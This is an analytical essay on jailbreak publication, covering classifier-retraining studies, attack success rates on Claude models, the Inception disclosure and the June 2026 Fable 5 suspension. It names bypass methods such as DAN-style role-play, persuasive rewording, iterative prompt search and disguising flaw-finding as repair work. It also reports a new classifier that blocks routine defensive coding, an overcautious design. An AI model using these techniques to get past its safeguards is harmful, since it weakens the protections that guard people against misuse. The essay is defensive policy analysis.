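People who reject refusals as a safeguard can disagree about whether to publish jailbreaks. The liberty argument supports publication, since on that view a jailbreak gives users something they should have had anyway. The futility argument gives much less reason to publish, because if attackers can switch models, a new jailbreak adds little to what they can do and patching it adds little protection.

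Schulhoff comes close to this second position, calling research into new attacks "almost entirely useless" because everyone already knows each new model can be broken. Schulhoff makes an exception for AI companies checking the worst their models can do, and would like other researchers to work on defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to provide early warning of what attackers could do with the latest models, so that others can prepare. For this purpose, what the model does after the jailbreak matters more than the prompt, and a researcher could report the danger without publishing the prompt.

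Pliny wants the wording published too. They told TWiT that even well-known independent researchers struggle to get unrestricted versions of models, so jailbreaks let more people explore what the models can do. This is a good reason to share jailbreaks among researchers, but it is in tension with the claim that publishing them creates little danger. The newest models are worth exploring because they can do things that older ones can't, and an attacker might want the jailbreak for the same reason.

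## Whether publishing a jailbreak leads to a lasting repair

Publishing a jailbreak gives it to both attackers and the developer. Hobbyists who defend the practice assume that the developer then repairs the weakness, and that the repair also stops reworded versions and carries over to the next model. One prompt that Shen and colleagues tested in 2023 gives some reason to doubt this, because it had been online for more than 240 days and still worked almost every time. A single prompt is weak evidence, but researchers have since measured how well defences work as jailbreaks change.

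### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues made the most direct measurement. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They used it to test a classifier that decides whether to block a user's prompt.

Piet's team could not see any company's traffic, so they estimated which jailbreaks people were using each day. They drew 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks from archived copies of the website Jailbreak Chat, taking ten for each day. They assumed that half of users chose a prompt in proportion to its net votes and the other half in proportion to how quickly it was gaining votes. The remaining 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team relabelled because many of its prompts were not reusable jailbreaks. They then added a different forbidden request to each jailbreak that lacked one,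 so that the classifier could not do well by memorising the requests.

A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. It missed about 4% over the whole period, and weekly retraining cut that to 0.3%. In both cases, the researchers set the classifier to block 0.1% of harmless requests.

Out of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, then, about 400 would get past the old classifier and 30 past the retrained one. Out of a million harmless requests, each classifier would block 1,000. When the researchers examined the jailbreaks that the retrained classifier missed, 43% had failed to get a harmful answer from the model they were testing. At that rate, about 17 of the 30 would succeed.

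These results support the view that jailbreaks can be repaired. Even the classifier that nobody updated caught more than 90% of jailbreaks after nine months, which suggests that most of the newer prompts resembled older ones.

### How a classifier can label its own training data

Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month of prompts, because checking every prompt by hand each week would be far too expensive. After that, the current classifier labelled each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers trained a new classifier on those and all earlier labels. This worked as well as training on the correct labels, with both methods catching 99.7% of jailbreaks.

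Training each new classifier on the previous one's labels works because public jailbreaks changed gradually. If someone rewrites a third of a known prompt, the current classifier still recognises the other two-thirds and labels the whole prompt a jailbreak. The next classifier learns the new wording from that labelled prompt and can then recognise a later version that keeps only the new part.

A wholly new attack breaks this chain. The classifier doesn't recognize it and labels the prompt harmless, and the error carries over to the next classifier. The researchers tested two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in the training data. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, the classifier caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Their separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt's wording also unlocks other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%.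 The monitor can detect unfamiliar attacks because it tests how the wording affects a model and doesn't rely on similarity to earlier attacks.

Mistakes can also build up when the first set of labels is too small. With one week of human labels instead of a month, and a looser 1% limit on false positives, the self-labelling classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks. The classifier without retraining caught 98.0%, so the updates slightly reduced detection in that test.

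The main results are probably close to a best case for the classifier. The data are three years old, and every attack is a single message written by a person who does not know about the classifier or adapt to it. The 3,000 jailbreaks from Jailbreak Chat came from only 76 different prompts, so each prompt appeared about 39 times on average, with a new request attached. This repetition gives a classifier many more chances to learn each prompt than it would get if people edited their prompts until they worked.

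This experiment also poses a problem for the argument that publication produces repairs. The classifier learned from the prompts that simulated users sent, so it didn't depend on anyone reading a forum. A public post would help such a system mainly by causing many people to send the same prompt, and those people would be trying to use the jailbreak.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a similar process in commercial use rather than in simulation, in which a small classifier went through six rounds of updates. Software watched live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for kinds of harm that the classifier did not yet cover, and AI agents then prepared each update. The paper also points out that most standard tests for such classifiers are fixed, so a classifier can score well on them and still miss attacks that appeared later.

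### Repairs from a single example

A developer may need only a few examples of a jailbreak to respond to it. Peng and colleagues tested six attack strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different forbidden requests. The researchers retrained a classifier on these imitations and on ordinary queries, and adjusted its threshold so that it would not simply refuse more queries of every kind.

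New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often. Altered versions of the strategies, which stood in for attackers' attempts to get around the patch, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If an attack had worked 60% of the time, the original version would now work in about one attempt in 400 and the altered version in about one in 25. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

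Some kinds of jailbreak are harder for a classifier to learn to detect. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a classifier reached its best performance against fixed templates after two rounds of updates. It learned to detect disguised or translated requests more slowly, and its success rate against them often levelled off at a lower level. This fits Peng's results, since imitations of a template look like the original, while two similar requests can look unrelated once they are disguised.

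This research is the best evidence that telling a developer about a jailbreak can quickly lead to a useful repair. It is weaker evidence for publishing it, because one example in a private email would have worked just as well. Publishing has an advantage when a jailbreak affects several companies' models, since a public post reaches all of them, including any the finder did not think to contact.

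The example does have to include both the exact prompt and the model's answer. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of repairs that alter a model's internal activity, uses only prompts paired with the clearly harmful answers that a particular model gave. If an answer is borderline, researchers can't easily tell whether a repair removed the bad behaviour. They also need the exact prompt to check whether the repair damaged the model's answers to similar requests. A screenshot of a shocking answer posted on X is therefore a poor starting point for a repair, though it may embarrass the company.

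For a quick response to be enough, Peng and colleagues write, the developer has to discover the jailbreak before many people misuse it and be able to update its system promptly. Bug bounties might help with discovery, as might monitoring if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of criminals. The approach suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to step in. It is inadequate if one answer could cause serious harm, because the patch would come after that answer. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it, a possibility their experiments did not test.

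### Old templates and adaptive attacks

Newer models resist older attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a test of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a single series. Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones because they could not follow the more complicated jailbreaks and so produced answers that were useless to an attacker.

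*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that this progress depends heavily on the kind of attack. Franco began testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

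| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision of one prompt (partial data) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Search through many versions of a prompt | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates included role-play in the style of DAN. Their success rates are per prompt, and the researchers put each request into six templates, so an attacker who tried all six would do somewhat better. But even if every success involved a different request, the templates would have worked on only about 1.0% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Those figures are far below the rates for the search, where each search counts as one attempt however many versions of the prompt it tries.

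Repairs to the oldest public jailbreaks appear to have lasted, at least on these two models. Hobbyists can reasonably claim some credit, since their prompts made the weakness obvious and gave researchers examples to train on. But academics had also published the search and persuasion methods by early 2024, and those still work, so publicity doesn't explain the difference. A template has recurring features that a model or classifier can learn, whereas a search generates new wording for each request and changes it when the model refuses.

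Successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of revision, and an unrestricted open-weight model did the rewriting without any human expert.

Fable 5.1 gives more reason to doubt that repairs last. Persuasion attacks almost never worked on Fable 5, but they succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about three months later. However, the search attack's success rate on child-safety requests nearly halved, from 10.2% to 5.5%.

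Fable 5 did better partly because it answered less often. It returned an answer in 56% of the attempts that all three models faced, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, a fairly small gap. The gap remained large for persuasion, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

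Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco argues that this can't explain the whole gap, because a better attacker should have helped about equally with both methods. That's reasonable, but persuasion may depend more on the attacker's writing than a search does. Franco had not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. Nobody has checked a large sample of the judges' decisions by hand, and the tests did not include all the monitoring that Anthropic uses in practice. The absolute rates are therefore less certain than the contrast between fixed templates and adaptive attacks.

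### The Inception report

Inception, a publicly documented jailbreak from the storytelling family, offers a more direct test of whether publication leads to a lasting repair. David Kuszmar, a security researcher, discovered it and reported it through the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws to the companies concerned. According to the center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), almost the same wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot.

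The centre notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its note, VU#667211, on 25 April. The note also covers a second jailbreak, reported by Jacob Liddle. The centre rated both as low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for many purposes because they affect so many services.

The note is unclear about what happened next. It says various companies had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the only company statement it contains is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as "Unknown". It lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

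Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described several such weaknesses and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. Two of his seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which called them "resolved", according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market launch in November, he tried the Inception jailbreak again and found that exactly the same prompts worked on Claude. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

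If the researcher is right, Inception worked about 19 months after its publication, on a service whose developer had received the prompts directly. This would be a serious failure, since blocking an exact copy of a known prompt is about the easiest repair. But the evidence is one researcher's account of his own test, and judging it would require knowing which Claude model he used, how many times he tried, and what Claude wrote in response.

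The patch described as "resolved" may also have been partial or temporary. If it only lowered the jailbreak's success rate, some repeated attempts would still get through. Or it may have worked on the models of early 2025, and Anthropic may have lost it when training their replacements. The change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 makes such a loss plausible. OpenAI says it reruns old jailbreaks to make sure they stay blocked, and this kind of check should catch Inception if the developer keeps the prompt in its tests.

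Anthropic usually responds to reports of bypassed safeguards by saying that Claude has several layers of protection. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," a spokesperson, Paruul Maheshwary, said in May, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026). She was speaking about safeguards in general, six months before Kuszmar's new test. Her point is fair, because Anthropic could still notice and ban someone who used Inception repeatedly, but it doesn't explain why a prompt would work again after the company had called it resolved.

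Other reports have had better results. In August 2026, Willison described a study in which researchers got several companies' models to reveal hidden reasoning. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. The flaw was partly in the ordinary software around the models, which is easier to repair than the models themselves. The researchers had also reported the flaw before they published, so this is another success for reporting flaws to companies, but not clearly for publishing them.

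### Why some people keep a jailbreak private

Piet and colleagues describe how jailbreaks stop working as companies add them to their safety training, so users need new ones. If publishing a jailbreak gets it patched sooner, anyone who wants to keep using it has a reason to keep it private, as the secretive Discord groups of 2023 already understood.

Publishing a jailbreak speeds up a patch partly because more people use it. Suppose that each use has a one in 10,000 chance of being noticed by the developer. If someone keeps the prompt private and uses it 50 times a week, the developer has about a 23% chance of noticing it within a year. If they post it and other people use it 50,000 times a week, the chance is over 99% within a single week. These numbers are invented, but the difference would be large under most reasonable assumptions.

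The incentive to keep a jailbreak private varies from person to person. A hobbyist who wants an audience loses little when a prompt stops working, because the post has already attracted one. A novelist who needs the prompt every day, or a seller whose customers pay for it, loses much more. The incentive is strongest for criminals with a rare and powerful jailbreak.

Developers who rely on public posts may therefore see a misleading sample. They will get many jailbreaks that were easy to find or fun to show off, and fewer that somebody thought worth keeping private. A model could improve against the public jailbreaks while remaining weak against the private ones. *PrompTrend* found no high-risk jailbreaks on public forums, which is consistent with this, though its scoring system may also explain the result.

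When a jailbreak stays private, the weakness lasts longer, but far fewer people can exploit it, perhaps a dozen instead of many thousands. Whether this is better for everyone else depends on who those people are. A private group of fiction writers does little harm, but one extortion gang might do more harm than all the visitors to a subreddit.

People also have more reason to hide a jailbreak when patches work. If Inception really did survive 19 months of publicity, its users had no need to hide it. If a developer improves its patches, people might post fewer of their best jailbreaks. The developer can offset this by paying for private reports. A prize of $25,000 is probably more than most hobbyists would gain from keeping a prompt secret, but it may not persuade someone who earns a living from one.

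### What developers could measure

Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test of a defence would use companies' own traffic, which the researchers could not access because of privacy restrictions. The companies could run such a test themselves and publish dates and totals without releasing any prompts or conversations.

Researchers already keep records of this sort for ordinary software. *Aftershock* (2026) tracks how long Android systems remained exposed after developers fixed a flaw in Linux, on which Android is built. Of 201 cases in which a monthly version of Android's core software was initially vulnerable, 39.3% still lacked the fix after 30 days, 8.5% after 90 days and none after 180. Fixes took longer to reach Google's Pixel phones, where half of the eight cases remained unpatched after 180 days and none after a year. The researchers also ran each of 17 working attacks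 ten times on a fresh system, because even a real software attack does not succeed every time.

A record of jailbreaks would have to keep tracking each one after it is patched. An AI company can update a classifier for all its users at once, so distributing a patch is less of a problem than it is with phones. But the patch may weaken later, when people reword the prompt or the company releases a new model. The company would need to keep each jailbreak, run it many times on every new release, and report how often it and its close variants succeeded after 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. It should also report false positives, since it could keep any jailbreak blocked by refusing many harmless requests.

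To find out whether publication helps, the company would also have to record when it first saw each jailbreak in its logs, when anyone reported it privately, when it appeared in public and when a patch went out. It could then compare the jailbreaks that people posted publicly, those they reported only to the company, and those the company found itself. If the posted ones were repaired faster and the repairs lasted at least as long, the case for public jailbreaking as free red-teaming would be much stronger. If private reports did just as well, hobbyists could get the same repairs without giving the prompts to everyone else.

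A simple comparison could still mislead, because people choose what to publish. Posted jailbreaks may be easier to patch than privately reported ones, or they may attract attention because they are unusually powerful. To reduce this bias, the company could compare jailbreaks from the same family with similar success rates. It could also ask finders to let it choose at random whether they publish after 30 days or after 90. If it patched the 30-day jailbreaks sooner, the earlier publication date would probably be the reason.

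## Whether a public jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do

A working jailbreak is dangerous only if it gives an attacker uplift, meaning help they could not have got another way. It may give none because the jailbroken model answers poorly, or because the attacker can get equally good answers from a search engine or another model. Researchers have measured the quality of jailbroken answers fairly well but have seldom compared them with what an attacker could find elsewhere.

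### The quality of jailbroken answers

Early studies often counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that this greatly exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked. They tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated the request into a rarely used language. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent.

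Their own test, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden requests and scores each answer by

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

where "refused" is either 0 or 1 and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense scores 0, the same as one that refuses.

To check the scoring, five people rated 1,361 answers that four models gave under 17 jailbreaks, some from social media and Jailbreak Chat. On a scale from 0 to 1, counting non-refusals overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. The ranking of jailbreaks by non-refusals had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce less useful answers. Many success rates from 2023, including those in *Jailbroken*, which accepted inaccurate answers, are therefore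 weak evidence of how much a criminal would have gained.

StrongREJECT does not measure uplift. Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well in an hour, so that researchers could publish the answers safely. A jailbreak with a perfect score on this test might therefore save someone only an hour of research per question.

Measured success rates still depend heavily on the choice of grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translation ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

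Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, 100 times each. By the stricter measure, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of these may be grading errors, since grading 100 answers per request leaves many chances for a mistake. Still, a fair test of a jailbreak should compare it with repeating the request without one, and with using an old, small model, which may give an attacker some of the same help on its own.

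### The jailbreak tax

It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models and marked their answers. In some tests they caused the refusals by adding an instruction or more training. In others they reworded maths questions to sound criminal, and wrote a matching set about subjects such as unicorns to check that strange wording alone did not confuse the model.

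They defined the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without restrictions

and counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. One version of Llama 3.1, for example, normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. A tax of 91% would leave it solving about 8%.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks with similar success rates. Filling the prompt with examples reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, while PAIR's repeated rewriting reduced it the most. Because some attacks caused almost no loss, the losses must have come mainly from the attacks and not from the training that made the models refuse.

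Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as large for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Most came from experienced red-teamers, many through Anthropic's bug bounty. The table gives the main results from both studies.

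| Model | Task | Jailbreaks | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Maths | Eight types | Almost none to 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums reworded to sound criminal | Several types | Up to 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biology questions | Average of 28 | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | Biology questions | Average of 28 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | Biology questions | Automated search | 2% |
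| Claude Opus 4.6, without refusal training | A task carried out with tools | Average of a subset | 40% |

The two studies may disagree because they used different jailbreaks. In the 2026 study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request. Weaker models often failed to work out the question, and stronger ones lost less performance because they could read it. The heaviest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks that surrounded a readable question with distracting material, so being able to decode text would not help.

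The 7.7% figure is probably a little low for a real attacker. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the results of whichever worked best for each jailbreak and set of questions. They could pick the best one because they had the correct answers, which someone developing a weapon would not have. Anthropic's current classifiers also blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks, so an attacker could not have used those on the protected models.

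The tax affects whether an attacker should bother with a jailbreak or switch to a weaker model that doesn't refuse. If both options cost the same, the jailbreak is worth using when

(1 − tax) × accuracy of the stronger model > accuracy of the weaker model

If a jailbreak lowers the stronger model's accuracy by 7.7%, a weaker model without a jailbreak is the better choice only if it has more than 92% of the stronger model's original accuracy. If the loss is 40%, the weaker model needs just over 60%. In the biology tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on average than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. But the 40% figure comes from a preliminary experiment with tools. If that result holds up, jailbreaks help attackers less than the question-and-answer tests suggest when models carry out whole tasks, which is an increasingly common use.

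### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about what a jailbroken model could add to what attackers can already do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about hacking or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead.

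The next day, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny posted screenshots and said they had used several AI agents to get useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused in conversation, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It added that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

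Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly over what counts as a jailbreak. If Fable 5 answered requests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, Pliny had a jailbreak in the usual sense. Anthropic's narrower definition also requires getting past the core safeguards and getting meaningful help with something very dangerous. That definition is more useful for judging risk, but it lets a developer deny a jailbreak by denying that the answer was useful. Anthropic's claim that another model wrote some of the answers is plausible, since Opus 4.8 handles blocked requests, but only Anthropic has the logs to check it.

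Many readers missed the distinction. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*) and did not mention Anthropic's denial.

### Amazon's report and the suspension

The government acted mainly because of a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

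Hobbyists may have had a small part in the decision. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken the model also reportedly alarmed officials. It doesn't name the researcher, but the description fits Pliny. According to The Decoder, at least five other companies contacted senior officials, though it is unclear whether they had found anything themselves.

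On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so, an Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

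The rule also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had not explained its security concern in its letter and had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

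### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they presented the job as ordinary repair work, Fable 5 did it. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs.

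Moussouris considers this normal defensive work, because programmers need to be able to ask a model to repair faulty code, explain the repair and test it. She argues that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence, and that other models can do it anyway.

She has unusual authority on this subject because she co-authored the international standards for disclosing security flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Willison reports that she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she had already spent years arguing against export controls that hinder defenders. She wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so other specialists could not check her description.

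According to Anthropic, Fable 5 in one instance produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This doesn't contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack the fix should stop. But the same script is also useful to an attacker whose target hasn't installed the fix.

Anthropic then ran the same test on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the one demonstration of an attack, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its recent models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Fable 5 and Mythos 5 apart. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also said that other models could reproduce the findings, in a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals.

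This is strong evidence that the work in Amazon's report gave attackers no uplift, but much weaker evidence that the technique gives them none. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, which weaker models could also find. Someone using the same approach on difficult, unexamined code might have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a model of its class could find. Under Anthropic's rules, its classifiers should block that. To rule out this possibility, Anthropic would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and the weaker models can't, then count how many Fable 5 finds. Its published account describes no such test.

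### The government's reasons

Anthropic's argument about other models did not persuade officials, who told the company that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. The White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and that the government had reluctantly imposed the controls after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official said the controls did not apply to other companies' models because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

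This makes the government's case more reasonable than its critics allowed. If officials thought Fable 5 was uniquely capable, they could worry about any weakness in its safeguards, even if the first people to exploit it found nothing new. But that concern is about what the jailbreak might have unlocked, and officials would still have needed evidence that it gave users access to those capabilities.

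Other reasons had little to do with the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations than they had approved. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personal friction and reports that officials also claimed the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, but Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks.

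Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. He did not say what the evaluation had found.

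Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is consistent with Kessler's answer, since a model with strong safeguards can still be too risky to release. But without seeing the evaluation, nobody outside the government can tell whether it found uplift or only a bypass.

### The return and the cost of the patch

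The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure the model had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

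The classifier that Anthropic trained to stop the Amazon technique sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify all the flaws in Amazon's report and write the demonstration attack, so for that work the patch mostly changes which Claude model does it. The patch would reduce risk only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and Anthropic had dismissed that possibility.

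The new classifier's drawbacks are easier to see than its benefit. It blocks routine coding and debugging more often, and Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that these tasks are the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so a mistaken block leaves them with the weaker model. She also expected other American companies to make their safeguards more sensitive to avoid similar treatment. Anthropic acknowledged the extra false positives but did not say how many there were, so outsiders can't weigh them against the benefit.

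### A scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had argued without any agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is only informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

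| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns the jailbreak into an attack | Much skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
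| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level. Anthropic can raise that level but can't lower it. It might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak reveals a serious flaw in widely used software, if no quick patch is possible, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another.

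Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model then and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero and the jailbreak would fall to CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

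The scale supports part of the argument against publishing jailbreaks. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets none, so posting a jailbreak can raise its severity even if its wording stays the same. But posting can raise severity only if the capability gain is above zero. Many of hobbyists' favourite results, such as rude songs or drug recipes that anyone could look up, would score zero for capability gain even if the scale covered subjects other than hacking.

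Adding the axes together can produce odd results. If each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4, a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 would total 13. A secret, difficult one that gave expert-level help with a narrow range of attacks might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth and 0 on the other two, totalling 5. A government would probably worry more about the second if a hostile state had it. Anthropic could raise the second jailbreak's level at its discretion, but only if the assessor recognised that the total was misleading.

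### Who chooses the comparison

The capability gain depends on which existing tools the assessor compares the jailbreak with. For now, Anthropic would usually choose those tools for its own models, and it has a strong commercial interest in a low score. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report put the capability gain at zero, so the finding that took its best product off the market would have been rated CJS-0. Officials who thought the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher. The scale would have been useful for showing clearly where they disagreed, but not for settling who was right.

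The rule that nobody may lower the computed level does not solve this problem, because a generous choice of comparison would lower the score before the level is computed. An outside body such as CAISI could choose the comparison, or Anthropic could publish it along with the results so that others could repeat the test.

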